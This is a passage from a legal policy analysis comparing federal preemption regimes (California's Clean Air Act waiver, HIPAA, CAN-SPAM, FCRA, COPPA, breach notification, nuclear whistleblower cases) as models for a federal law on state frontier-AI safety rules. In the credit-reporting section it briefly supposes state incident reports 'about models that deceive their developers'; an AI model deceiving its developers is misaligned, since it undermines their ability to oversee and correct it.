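Vermont had copied California's rules, and car dealers and manufacturers sued there. After a 16-day trial, Judge William Sessions ruled for the state in *Green Mountain Chrysler v. Crombie* (2007). He reasoned that the fuel economy statute requires the Department of Transportation to consider other federal motor vehicle standards, and that a California standard counts as one once EPA has waived preemption for it. On this view, he had to reconcile two federal programs, so the Supremacy Clause did not apply. He added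 that Vermont would win even under an ordinary preemption analysis. The rules were more than a fuel economy standard because they also covered greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, including refrigerant leaking from air conditioners.

Sessions had some support from *Massachusetts v. EPA*, which the Supreme Court had decided five months earlier. The Court held that greenhouse gases are pollutants under the Clean Air Act and rejected the argument that EPA could not regulate them because doing so would overlap with fuel economy standards. But that case involved two federal agencies. It is less clear whether a state rule becomes federal because a federal agency has permitted it, since section 209(b) lifts only the ban in section 209 itself. In December 2007, a federal judge in California reached the same result as Sessions. The manufacturers then dropped their challenges as part of a 2009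 agreement on national standards, so the appeals court never reviewed the reasoning in *Crombie*.

The same thing could happen in AI law. Congress might pass one statute that lets California keep its frontier AI rules, and then a cybersecurity statute that bars state laws "related to" the security of AI systems. Developers would argue that the later statute bars California's rules on protecting model weights. Congress could prevent the dispute by stating in the later statute that the earlier exception still applies.

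### Purchase rules and software updates

States have also tried to regulate without setting a "standard" for manufacturers. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in the Los Angeles area, required operators of fleets such as buses, garbage trucks and airport shuttles to choose low-emission or alternative-fuel models when they bought or leased vehicles. The district had no waiver for these rules and argued that it didn't need one, because manufacturers could still make and sell any vehicle California had already approved.

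In *Engine Manufacturers Association v. South Coast* (2004), the Supreme Court rejected that argument by eight votes to one. Justice Scalia wrote that a "standard" is a requirement about a vehicle's emissions, whether it applies to the manufacturer or the buyer. He reasoned that a manufacturer's right to sell federally approved vehicles would mean little if customers had no right to buy them. Justice Souter dissented, citing the presumption against preemption and Congress's purpose in 1967, which he took to be protecting manufacturers from having to build many different cars. In his view, fleet operators choosing among existing models did not threaten that purpose.

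The Court left open whether parts of the rules could survive, and in 2007 the Ninth Circuit upheld them as applied to state and local governments' own fleets. Section 209(a) does not restrict customers, including governments deciding what to buy for themselves.

This distinction would matter under an AI ceiling with similar wording. A state that could no longer require developers to publish a safety framework might instead forbid hospitals and banks in the state to use models from developers that have not published one. Under the reasoning in *Engine Manufacturers*, a court would probably treat that as the same requirement imposed on a different party. The state could more safely apply the condition to its own contracts, unless Congress also barred that.

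The word "new" also affected lawsuits against Volkswagen. The company sold about 585,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that turned on the full pollution controls only when it detected an emissions test. After selling the cars, it installed updates during recalls and servicing that made the deception work better. Volkswagen settled with the federal government, but Hillsborough County in Florida and Salt Lake County in Utah sued it for breaking local rules against tampering with emission controls.

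In *In re Volkswagen* (2020), the Ninth Circuit held that section 209(a) of the Clean Air Act preempted the counties' claims over software that Volkswagen installed in the factory, but not those over software it installed after sale. Under the act, a vehicle is new until its first buyer takes title. Section 209 also preserves the states' right to regulate the use and operation of registered vehicles. Volkswagen argued that only EPA should police changes a manufacturer makes to a whole fleet, since any county could otherwise demand enormous penalties on top of the federal ones. The court recognized how large the liability could become but found nothing in the act that gave EPA exclusive authority after sale. State courts have disagreed on the question. Alabama's supreme court rejected a similar suit in 2018, and Ohio's allowed one in 2021. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the Ninth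 Circuit's decision.

Volkswagen was therefore immune from local law for its original deception, but not for improving that deception after the cars were sold. Congress put the boundary at the first sale because carmakers finish most of their work by then. AI developers, by contrast, keep running a model on their own servers after release and keep changing it. Some AI bills distinguish developing a model from deploying it. Courts applying that distinction would have to decide whether an update that makes a released model more dangerous counts as development or deployment.

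### The waiver under four presidents

EPA had never completely refused California a waiver until the state asked to regulate greenhouse gases. The agency, then under President George W. Bush, announced its refusal in December 2007 and formally denied the waiver on March 6, 2008. It found that California did not need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions". Smog forms in Los Angeles because mountains trap exhaust from local traffic and sunlight makes it react. But greenhouse gases mix throughout the atmosphere, so EPA considered neither the causes nor the effects of climate change particular to California.

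After Barack Obama took office, EPA (2009) reconsidered the denial and granted the waiver in a decision published on July 8. The statute had not changed, but EPA returned to its earlier interpretation, under which the question is whether California needs a separate vehicle program at all, not whether it needs each new standard.

In September 2019, during Donald Trump's first term, EPA withdrew a waiver it had granted California in 2013 for greenhouse gas limits and electric car quotas. EPA had never revoked a waiver before, and the Clean Air Act has no procedure for doing so. The agency relied in part on NHTSA's simultaneous finding that the fuel economy statute barred both kinds of rule, the argument that had failed in *Crombie*. EPA also said that section 177 did not let other states copy California's greenhouse gas standards.

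The Biden administration undid all of this. NHTSA repealed its findings, and in March 2022 EPA restored the waiver, concluding that it should have kept to the grounds in section 209(b). Ohio and other states then challenged the exception itself, arguing that the Constitution does not allow Congress to give one state a power it denies to the rest. The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument in 2024.

Each of these decisions came from an agency, so the next president's appointees could reverse it. In 2025 Congress used a method that is harder to reverse. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel a recent agency rule by simple majorities, without the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. The agency may not then issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress authorizes it. EPA sent Congress three waivers that it had granted under Joe Biden. The Government Accountability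 Office and the Senate parliamentarian concluded that the act did not apply because waivers are not rules, but the Senate voted anyway. On June 12, Trump signed the three resolutions, which canceled the waivers for California's plan to end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035 and for two sets of truck standards. California and ten other states sued the same day.

In June 2026 EPA sent Congress four older waivers covering cars, trucks and lawn and garden equipment, including one from 2009. U.S. District Judge Beryl Howell blocked this on September 2 with a preliminary injunction (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*). The case depends on whether a waiver is a rule or an order, because Congress can generally use the Congressional Review Act against an agency's rules but not against its orders, which decide individual cases (Mindock, 2026,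 *A federal judge just suggested that EPA’s Zeldin may have misled Congress*). EPA had reclassified the waivers from orders to rules. Howell wrote that EPA could not do so for Congress's benefit "while ignoring any consequence" of the change, and directed the agency to restore the earlier position as far as it could.

Her ruling may be overturned. The Congressional Review Act restricts judicial review of actions taken under it, and at a hearing in August she had questioned whether she could hear the case at all (Guillén, *Judge mulls California challenge to Trump’s air waiver rollback*, 2026). The administration appealed on September 15, and on November 4 Senate Majority Leader John Thune and other Republicans asked the appeals court to overturn the ruling, citing that restriction. The Senate never voted on the four waivers and has effectively run out of time to do so under its rules, officials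 told Shepardson for *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* (2026). The lawsuit over the 2025 resolutions is still pending. As of late 2026, California has lost its newest waivers, still has the older ones, and is in court over both.

Carmakers changed their position too. Fu and Phillips-Robins write that the industry learned in the 1960s that it could accept two standards but no more. But in 2025, Toyota, General Motors and other manufacturers lobbied Congress for relief from California's standards. Section 177 prevented fifty sets of standards, as Congress intended, but it also allowed California's standards to spread to a large part of the national market, which gave manufacturers more reason to oppose them in Washington. Each policy change also disrupted their plans, because carmakers design models years before selling them.

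### A lead state for AI

Existing proposals for AI borrow parts of this design but do not name a lead state. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) comes closest, suggesting a federal baseline with waivers for states that want to test other safeguards, for instance against bias in hiring or predictive policing. The proposal is modeled on Medicaid, the health program that states run under federal standards, and any state could apply for a waiver. Center for American Progress (2025) cites the Clean Air Act as an example of a federal baseline that states may exceed. That is broadly true for factories and power plants, but for new cars the other 49 states may exceed federal standards only by adopting California's.

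OpenAI favors letting states copy one another's AI laws without a federal waiver. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, calls this "reverse federalism". States would pass matching laws, as California, New York and Illinois have roughly done, until they amount to a national standard that Congress can adopt. Lehane is OpenAI's head of global affairs, and the company has an obvious interest in keeping state laws alike. He eventually wants a single national regime, whereas section 209 lets California keep experimenting after Congress has acted.

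Congress could easily draft an AI version of section 209. It could bar state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk and require a federal agency to waive the bar for any state whose law was in force before July 2026. Only California would qualify, because the New York and Illinois acts take effect in January 2027. Those two states could enforce their laws only where they matched California's. New York would have to replace its 72-hour reporting deadline with California's 15-day one, and Illinois would have to drop its annual audit requirement unless California adopted the same one. Developers would face at most two sets of rules, but the strictest duties states have enacted so far would no longer apply.

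The bigger difficulty is that a carmaker can fit different equipment to cars for different states, while a frontier AI developer trains one model at great expense and offers it everywhere. The developer's safety framework also describes how the whole company works, and a framework published online for California can be read in Texas too. For disclosure duties, letting one state lead therefore costs developers fairly little, since they write one more document rather than build a second product.

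A California exception for rules on the models themselves would give the state much more influence than it has over cars. A developer required to train a model differently or delay its release in California would probably do so for the whole country or withdraw from the state where many AI companies have their headquarters. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Reason that any comprehensive AI law in California would probably become the national standard because of the companies located there and the size of the market. R Street Institute's *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy* objects to that outcome in its title and doubts that state agencies have the capacity for such technical work. California had built up expertise in vehicle emissions before Congress acted in 1967, but its Office of Emergency Services has been receiving AI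 incident reports for less than a year.

Fu and Phillips-Robins think the case for federal rules is strongest for model development, because the market is national and the most serious risks call for federal security expertise. They also see value in letting states experiment with transparency rules in the near term. An exception limited to disclosure would fit both views, but it would not cover the power to order an emergency shutdown, which the November recommendations would give California.

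Congress would also have to choose the grounds on which the federal agency could refuse a waiver. If it copied the phrase "compelling and extraordinary conditions", California would face the same problem it did with greenhouse gases in 2008. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon threatens people everywhere, so an unsympathetic agency could find that California has no special need for its own rules. California could reply that many of the developers are in the state, but that doesn't show that Californians are at greater risk than anyone else.

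It would be safer to leave the agency out and write the exception into the statute, so that it applies automatically to any state law that meets a stated test, with courts settling disputes. If Congress preferred a waiver, it could set a fixed term, forbid early withdrawal, and specify that a waiver is an order, not a rule. Under those terms, EPA could not have canceled California's waiver midway in 2019, and the argument for using the Congressional Review Act would have been much weaker. A later Congress could still repeal the exception by ordinary legislation, but the bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate.

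## Privacy statutes: floors, ceilings and temporary preemption

Congress lets every state write its own rules for most kinds of personal data, whereas under the Clean Air Act only California can write its own standards for new cars. Congress has never passed a general privacy law, only separate statutes for medical records, bank records, credit reports, marketing email, children's data and a few other subjects. The Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and Privacy Law* (2025) finds that most of these statutes set a floor, and that states have added their own protections above it. But Congress set a ceiling for email, and for credit reports it combined a floor with a ceiling that was due to expire.

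### Two floors, and who decides which law is stricter

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) and its privacy rule restrict how hospitals, doctors and insurers disclose patients' information. Duke University's *Understanding Federal Preemption* uses HIPAA as its example of floor preemption. The floor works in two steps, set out in the eCFR's *Preemption of State Law*.

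A judge first asks whether the state provision is "contrary" to the federal one. The rule defines that word by the two tests for conflict preemption, impossibility and obstacle. A state provision that is not contrary stays in force, whether it is strict or lenient. If it is contrary, it still survives if it concerns the privacy of health information and is "more stringent" than the federal rule. A state provision is more stringent if it does at least one of the following:

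- restricts a use or disclosure that the federal rule would allow;
- gives patients greater rights to see or correct their records;
- gives patients more information about how others use their records and about their own rights;
- strengthens the permission that a patient has to give, for instance by limiting how long it lasts;
- requires more detailed records or reports, or requires organizations to keep them longer;
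- protects the patient's privacy better in any other respect.

*How do I know if a State law is "more stringent"*, from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which wrote the rule, gives the example of a state law that lets patients see their records sooner. Each state provision is compared separately with the federal rule. A state with strict consent rules and weak access rules therefore keeps the consent rules but may lose the access rules, whereas California can offset a weak car standard with a strong one.

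The definition also settles which direction counts as stricter. A state can't claim to be more stringent by keeping patients from seeing their own files, because the first test excludes disclosures to the patient. A federal AI floor would need to be equally specific. Suppose a state requires a two-line incident report within 72 hours and Congress requires a full one within 15 days. The state rule is stricter on speed but weaker on content. If the state also publishes its reports, its rule does more for transparency but possibly less for security. Several AI proposals of autumn 2026 would keep stronger state law, and HIPAA suggests that Congress should list the ways in which a law can be stronger instead of leaving judges to weigh one against another.

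HIPAA's drafting also avoids the problem in *Geier*, where a savings clause failed to protect a state claim that obstructed federal aims. HIPAA treats a state law that obstructs federal aims as "contrary," but its exception for stricter state laws covers contrary ones. HHS has explained that a stricter state provision on the privacy of HIV patients therefore prevails even when it conflicts with the federal rule.

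Two other exceptions apply whether or not the state law is stricter. States may require reports of disease, injury, child abuse, births and deaths, and they may require health plans to open their records for audits and licensing. Congress could exempt state AI incident reports and audits in the same way, so courts would not have to decide whether a 72-hour or 15-day deadline is stricter.

HHS has refused to rule on whether particular state laws are more stringent, so companies have to apply the tests themselves and defend their conclusions in court if challenged.

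Congress handled that problem differently in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 (GLBA), which requires financial institutions to let customers opt out before sharing their personal information with outside companies. The act's preemption clause leaves state law in force except where it is inconsistent with the act, and a state law that gives a person greater protection does not count as inconsistent. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau determines whether a state law gives greater protection, either on its own initiative or in response to a petition. It took over this role from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under a 2010 law.

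California and Vermont used this freedom to require financial institutions to get a customer's consent first. An agency can give companies a clear answer sooner than a series of lawsuits would, but its answer may change with the administration, as the bureau's view of state credit reporting laws did in 2025.

### CAN-SPAM: a ceiling with an exception for deception

In September 2003, California Governor Gray Davis signed a law banning marketing email to or from California unless the recipient had consented or already did business with the sender. Recipients could sue for $1,000 per message. The ban was due to take effect on January 1, 2004, but the federal CAN-SPAM Act, which President George W. Bush signed on December 16, 2003, took effect the same day and displaced the ban before anyone could enforce it.

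The federal rule was much weaker. A company may email anyone until the recipient asks it to stop, as long as the message identifies its source accurately and offers a way to opt out. Individual recipients can't sue under the act. Congress justified a single national rule partly by arguing that an email address doesn't reveal which state its owner lives in, so an honest sender couldn't know which law applied. That argument is weaker for AI developers, who know which states require reports from them. But Congress could again preempt a state rule before it takes effect. Illinois's audit requirement starts in January 2028, and a federal ceiling enacted in 2027 could remove it before the first audit.

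CAN-SPAM preempts any state law that "expressly regulates" the use of email to send commercial messages, except to the extent that the law "prohibits falsity or deception" in a message. It also preserves general state laws on trespass, contract and tort, and state laws on fraud and computer crime. An AI clause that used "expressly regulates" without listing similar exceptions would leave courts to infer that such laws survive.

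In *Omega World Travel v. Mummagraphics* (2006), the Fourth Circuit read CAN-SPAM's exception for deception more narrowly than its wording suggests. An Oklahoma company had complained about 11 emails advertising cruises. Their headers named a server that the sender no longer used, and the return address did not work. Oklahoma law prohibited false information about an email's origin, but each message contained an unsubscribe link and the sender's real contact details, so the errors misled nobody about who had sent it. The court held that CAN-SPAM preempted Oklahoma's law as applied to immaterial errors. It read "falsity" alongside "deception" and concluded that Congress meant to preserve claims for wrongful misrepresentation, not for every error.

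The Ninth Circuit followed in *Gordon v. Virtumundo* (2009). James Gordon had collected thousands of marketing emails and sued under a Washington law against obscuring a message's origin. He objected that addresses such as "CriminalJustice@vm-admin.com" did not name the marketing company. The court answered that the domain was registered to the company and that anyone could look up the registration. It found the information incomplete but not deceptive, so his state claims failed.

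A California appeals court read the exception more broadly in *Hypertouch v. ValueClick* (2011). It agreed that a false statement had to be material, but held that a state need not make the plaintiff prove every element of fraud, such as reliance on the statement. The ruling leaves states some room to make deception easier to prove.

California, New York and Illinois all prohibit developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a federal AI law included an exception of this kind, that prohibition would probably survive for material falsehoods, but the duty to publish a framework would not. Oddly, a state attorney general could then sue a developer that lied about its safeguards but not one that published nothing.

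### Credit reports: the sunset that became permanent

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 (FCRA) governs the companies that compile credit reports, and the lenders and debt collectors that supply them with information. It generally sets a floor, displacing state laws only where they are inconsistent with it. In 1996 Congress made it a ceiling for a list of topics, such as the duties of companies that supply information. States may impose no "requirement or prohibition" on those topics, though Congress exempted particular laws in California, Massachusetts and Vermont.

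The 1996 ceiling was a compromise with a time limit. After January 1, 2004, a state could pass a new law on the listed topics if the law explicitly stated that it was meant to supplement the federal act and gave consumers greater protection. State laws from before 2004 would have stayed preempted until a legislature passed them again, although people usually describe the preemption as expiring.

No state got to use the clause. As the date approached, banks and credit bureaus warned of a patchwork of state rules and pressed for a permanent national standard. Consumer groups had leverage because the industry needed Congress to act and they did not. Bush signed the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act on December 4, 2003, four weeks before the deadline. It deleted the sunset and added topics to the preempted list. In return, consumers got new protections against identity theft and a free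 annual credit report from each national bureau.

The temporary ban on state taxes on internet access followed a similar course. Congress imposed it for three years in 1998, extended it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. Two cases don't prove that every sunset fails, but in both the companies that benefited had years to organize around a rule they wanted to keep. The same could happen with a draft AI bill that would preempt state laws for three years, as GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports. A sunset also needs a clause on what happens afterward, including whether existing state laws revive on their own, which they would not do on FCRA's model.

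As with greenhouse gases and fuel economy, one federal statute can preempt a state law that another allows. FCRA's ceiling soon displaced part of California's financial privacy law, which GLBA's floor had allowed. The California law also let customers stop a bank from sharing their data with its own affiliates, but FCRA lists affiliate sharing among its preempted topics, and GLBA provides that it does not limit FCRA. In *American Bankers Association v. Gould* (2005), the Ninth Circuit held that FCRA preempted California's rule for the information FCRA covers. The court later preserved the rule for other data.

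The ceiling is now permanent, but its scope is still disputed. FCRA preempts state requirements "with respect to any subject matter regulated under" particular sections, and it briefly describes each section, for example as "relating to information contained in consumer reports". Credit bureaus argue that this description defines the preempted subject, so states may not regulate the contents of credit reports at all. States argue that the description merely labels the section, so FCRA preempts only state rules on the specific matters the section regulates.

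In 2019, Maine passed laws that kept recent medical debts off credit reports and removed debts resulting from economic abuse, such as when a partner forced someone to borrow. The Consumer Data Industry Association, which represents the credit bureaus, sued. A district judge read the federal law broadly and found Maine's laws preempted. In *Consumer Data Industry Association v. Frey* (2022), the First Circuit rejected that reading and sent the case back for a narrower comparison with the federal section.

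The Ninth Circuit took the same approach in *Aargon Agency v. O'Laughlin* (2023). Nevada required debt collectors to notify debtors and then wait 60 days before reporting a medical debt. FCRA requires collectors to report accurate information and disclose disputes, but it has no rule on when they must report a debt, so Nevada's waiting period survived. The Congressional Research Service explains that both courts relied on the Supreme Court's towed car case, in which the words "with respect to" narrowed a broad preemption clause.

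In July 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published an interpretation that matched *Frey* and left states free to regulate medical debt in credit reports. It withdrew that interpretation in May 2025 and in October issued a new one, under which FCRA generally preempts state laws on broad areas of credit reporting. Neither interpretation binds judges. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts have had to interpret statutes for themselves, and the rulings of the First and Ninth Circuits remain binding within those circuits. Still, the new interpretation gives credit bureaus an official document to cite elsewhere and gives a cautious state legislature a reason to wait.

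This dispute matters for any AI preemption clause that lists subjects. If Congress barred state requirements "with respect to" incident reporting under a named section, and that section covered only the theft of model weights, a state could argue under *Frey* that it may still require reports about models that deceive their developers. Developers would answer that Congress had preempted all state incident reporting requirements.

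### Children's data and parallel duties

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires websites and apps to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. The FTC and state attorneys general enforce the act, which bars states from imposing liability "inconsistent with" its treatment of the same conduct. Families can't sue under COPPA itself. Whether they can sue under a state law that forbids the same conduct depends on what "inconsistent" means.

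Parents in several states sued Google and the owners of children's channels on YouTube, alleging that the defendants had tracked children for advertising without consent. Google had already paid $170 million in 2019 to settle similar charges by the FTC and New York. A district judge dismissed the parents' state-law claims as preempted, but the Ninth Circuit revived them in *Jones v. Google* (2023). It reasoned that a ban on inconsistent state laws implies that consistent ones survive, and that Congress would hardly have preserved those laws while abolishing every remedy for breaking them. The court also concluded that an additional remedy for the same wrong did not make state law inconsistent. Google agreed in 2025 to pay $30 million to settle the case.

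Two federal district courts, in Illinois and South Carolina, had reached the opposite conclusion from the Ninth Circuit. They reasoned that Congress had deliberately left enforcement to public officials and that private suits would undermine that choice. The argument has some force, because an agency can decline to pursue a trivial violation, but thousands of plaintiffs' lawyers will not all do the same. Even so, the text of the clause supports the Ninth Circuit, because it does not make the federal remedies exclusive, which Congress could have done in a few words.

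The idea that a state may enforce a duty matching the federal one comes from *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed, and she sued the manufacturer under Florida law. The federal statute barred state requirements for medical devices that were "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. All nine justices agreed that Florida could award damages for violating duties that federal law already imposed. The majority held that such a remedy is not an additional requirement. It also allowed a state claim to require more proof than the federal rule, such as proof of negligence, because that makes the state duty narrower.

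The state requirement has to parallel the federal one closely. In *Monsanto v. Durnell*, the Supreme Court refused to treat state and federal duties as the same merely because both aimed at adequate warnings. But SB 53 imposes the kind of duty that a state could match exactly. If Congress required developers to comply with their own published frameworks, a state law with the same requirement would have a good chance of surviving under *Medtronic*, and the state could attach its own penalties. Developers would then face one set of rules and several enforcers. Congress could prevent that by making federal enforcement exclusive, and judges like those in Illinois and South Carolina might infer exclusivity even if the statute didn't specify it.

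### Breach notification: incident reports without a federal law

Data breach notification is the longest-running example of states requiring reports while Congress does nothing. In 2002 a hacker broke into a California payroll database with records on about 265,000 state employees. The legislature responded with the first law requiring organizations to tell people when someone had stolen their unencrypted personal data. It took effect in July 2003.

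California's notification law became well known because of ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal data. ChoicePoint found that it had sold records on about 145,000 people to criminals posing as legitimate customers. In early 2005 it notified about 35,000 Californians, because only California required notice. Officials in other states demanded the same for their residents, and ChoicePoint notified everyone else. Dozens of states passed their own notification laws over the next few years, and in 2018 Alabama became the last state to do so.

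State breach notification laws differ in what counts as personal data, when a breach is serious enough to report, and how fast a company must give notice. Florida allows 30 days and Delaware allows 60. California required notice without unreasonable delay until January 2026, when it switched to a 30-day limit. Companies with customers across the country have to check each law, and many plan around the strictest.

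Businesses have asked Congress for a single rule since 2005. They came closest in the next decade with the U.S. House's *Data Security and Breach Notification Act of 2015* (2015), a draft meant to protect consumers from identity theft and replace the state laws. According to a memo from House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2015), one paragraph of the preemption section preserved state common law on breaches while another part displaced it, and negotiators were still discussing the scope of preemption. The committee approved a version that April. In July, 47 state and territorial attorneys general urged Congress not to preempt their laws, and the House never voted on the bill. Some federal rules cover particular industries, such as HIPAA's for health care, but there is still no general federal rule.

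Breach laws seem to have helped a little. In 2011 Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated that the laws had reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6%. That is a modest effect for so many statutes, although notices are also useful to people who can freeze their credit or change a password.

AI incident reporting laws may not spread from state to state as breach notification laws did. People in other states whose records ChoicePoint had sold learned about the breach because Californians received letters and talked to reporters. Under the state AI laws, developers report to officials in confidence, and the public sees only an anonymized summary, possibly a year or more later. A legislator in Ohio would therefore have few public details to cite in support of a similar bill. But there are few frontier developers, so laws in a handful of states may be enough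 to cover them all. Three slightly different deadlines are also far easier to manage than fifty, which weakens the patchwork argument for now.

### The general privacy bills of 2022, 2024 and 2026

California passed the first comprehensive state privacy law in 2018. By August 2025 at least 19 states had one, according to the Congressional Research Service. As more states passed laws, businesses had more reason to want a federal ceiling, and more state officials had a law of their own to defend against preemption.

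Congress came closest in 2022 with the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. The bill would have preempted state laws "covered by" its provisions, but its long list of exceptions preserved state laws on breach notification, employee privacy and general consumer protection. It also specifically preserved Illinois's biometric data law and Californians' right to sue after a breach. In July a House committee approved the bill 53 to 2. According to Cameron Kerry's *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round* (2026), Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a California Democrat, then declined to bring it to the floor because leaders in her state objected to losing parts of their law. Kerry, who has worked on privacy compromises at the Brookings Institution, adds that some influential California representatives told him they would have defied Pelosi had the bill reached a vote.

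The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 used similar wording but did not expressly preserve the Illinois and California provisions, though people could have obtained some of the same remedies. California's privacy agency opposed the preemption clause, arguing that states need to respond to new technologies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted a stronger clause and warned that small businesses might find a patchwork of state laws impossible to follow. This time, the bill also faced disputes over other provisions. Its Republican sponsor dropped a ban on discriminatory uses of data to satisfy her own party and lost Democratic support as a result. Republican leaders still opposed the bill, and Senator Ted Cruz objected to private lawsuits. The bill failed before the full committee could vote on it.

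Kerry sees a possible bargain in which states give up much of their authority in exchange for strong federal protections and some right to sue. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, was willing to accept preemption if the federal protections matched his state's. The 2022 bill roughly fit that description, but by Kerry's account, the current bill moves away from it.

House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act on April 21, 2026. The bill would not let individuals sue, and it would let companies largely set the limits on their own data collection through their privacy policies. It would also bar any state "law, rule, regulation, requirement, standard, or other provision" with legal force that relates to the act, as quoted in *The SECURE Data Act* by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The broad list of nouns matters as much as "relates to". The firm warns that this wording could displace lawsuits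 by people whose data a company failed to secure, including common-law suits. The Chamber of Commerce welcomes the breadth and argues in its *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act* that courts would read "related to" as a sign that Congress wanted one set of rules. Hawaii's consumer protection office opposes the bill because a federal ceiling would stop the state from responding to new risks, according to Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026).

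A companion bill would turn GLBA's floor into a ceiling. Section 301 of the U.S. House's *GUARD Financial Data Act* (2026) would delete the protection for stronger state laws and preempt state privacy and security requirements for financial data. It would also preempt such requirements for any financial institution the act covers, whatever data is involved. An AI clause written the same way around "frontier developers" could shield them from state rules on subjects that the federal statute does not address. Supporters of the financial bill argue that differing state rules make it harder for smaller firms to enter the market, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. In exchange, the bill would give customers some new federal rights, including a consent requirement for sensitive data such as health diagnoses.

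Neither bill looks likely to pass soon. StateScoop reported that committee members split along party lines at a June hearing on the SECURE Data Act, with Democrats objecting to the loss of state protections. In September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called the chance of a comprehensive law this year "vanishingly small" (Quinlan, 2026, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*). Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on January 3, 2027. By then, new privacy laws in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama will be in force or close to it, and Vermont's will follow in 2028, so the next bill that sets a ceiling will have to displace even more state law.

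## Incident reports and whistleblowers in fields that federal law occupies

State breach notification laws spread partly because Congress had passed no general rule for them to conflict with. By contrast, federal law regulates nuclear plants, oil tankers, employee benefit plans and airlines in detail, and in places it leaves the states no room to regulate. States have still tried to collect their own reports from these industries, and employees who lost their jobs after raising safety concerns have sued under state law. Courts have mostly ruled against the states and for the employees. Several cases are exceptions, and an AI developer could borrow their reasoning.

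### Nuclear safety

According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *English v. General Electric Co.* (1990), nuclear technology was a federal monopoly until 1954, when Congress allowed private companies to build reactors under federal licenses. In 1959 Congress gave states a limited role in regulating some radioactive materials. It also preserved their power to regulate "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards", but did not list the state laws it meant to displace.

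In the 1970s, California barred new nuclear plants until a state agency was satisfied that there was a way to store and dispose of their waste. In *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the federal government had occupied "the entire field of nuclear safety concerns", apart from limited powers it had expressly ceded to the states. A ban based on fear of radiation would therefore have been preempted. But California argued that a plant with nowhere to put its spent fuel might have to shut down, at great cost to customers, and the Court accepted this economic rationale and upheld the law.

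Under *Pacific Gas*, even a state law with an economic motive falls within the occupied field if it directly affects radiation safety in building or running a plant. The motive test also gives legislators a reason to describe safety rules as economic ones, and the Court has since been reluctant to apply it. In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), six justices upheld a state ban on uranium mining without asking whether fear of radiation lay behind it, because federal law does not regulate mining on private land. States could hardly defend their AI laws on economic grounds anyway, since the texts refer to catastrophic risk throughout.

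A year after *Pacific Gas*, in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Court let a state punish a nuclear company through a damages suit. In 1974 plutonium from a Kerr-McGee plant in Oklahoma had contaminated Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst there, and her apartment. She died in a car crash soon afterward, and her father sued on behalf of her estate. A jury awarded $10 million in punitive damages. Kerr-McGee argued, with good reason, that an award of that size regulates safety as surely as a rule does. Five justices held that federal law did not preempt punitive damages, mainly because the legislative history suggested that Congress had expected state suits over radiation injuries to continue. Egan, in *Wrongful Discharge and Federal Preemption*, quotes the majority's conclusion that Congress meant to keep both exclusive federal safety regulation and state damages awards, and "to tolerate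 whatever tension there was between them".

Vera English's case concerned retaliation rather than radiation safety itself. She worked as a laboratory technician at General Electric's nuclear fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, from 1972 to 1984. In 1984 she complained to her managers and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that, among other things, her co-workers were not cleaning up radioactive spills. When the company did nothing, she left a contaminated table uncleaned, marked the uranium with red tape, and a few days later showed her supervisor that it was still there. GE stopped work to inspect and clean the laboratory. It then charged English with knowingly failing to clean up contamination, moved her to other work and eventually dismissed her.

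A federal statute already prohibited such retaliation, and a Labor Department judge found that GE had violated it. But the statute gave employees only 30 days to complain, and the Secretary of Labor dismissed English's case because she had missed the deadline. She then sued under North Carolina law for intentional infliction of emotional distress, alleging that GE had removed her from the laboratory under guard, kept her under constant surveillance and isolated her from colleagues even at lunch. The lower courts dismissed the claim. Several other courts had dismissed similar claims by nuclear whistleblowers since 1986, according to the case history for the Fourth Circuit's *English v. General Elec. Co.* (1989).

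The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously revived her suit. Justice Blackmun, who had dissented in *Silkwood*, wrote that a state law falls within the occupied field only if it has "some direct and substantial effect" on decisions about radiation safety. He conceded that the suit might have some effect, since employers may change their safety practices if retaliation costs more. But he considered that effect too indirect, like that of minimum wage laws, which affect a nuclear plant's budget without regulating its safety. He also reasoned that it would be odd for Congress to allow suits over plutonium injuries but forbid suits over retaliation against people who report spills. Under GE's theory, he added, a state could not prosecute an employer who hired thugs to assault a whistleblower.

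GE also argued that the suit conflicted with the federal whistleblower statute. Its best argument was that if employees could sue later under state law, fewer would file federal complaints within the 30-day deadline, and regulators would hear about fewer hazards. Blackmun saw "some force" in this but called it too speculative, since most retaliation follows a report that federal regulators have already received. The statute generally gave the Secretary no power to award punitive damages, but this didn't prevent a state from allowing them, because states may ordinarily add liability beyond what federal law provides. The Justice Department filed a brief supporting English, citing the Labor Department's interest in full relief for whistleblowers and the nuclear regulator's interest in compliance with its safety rules.

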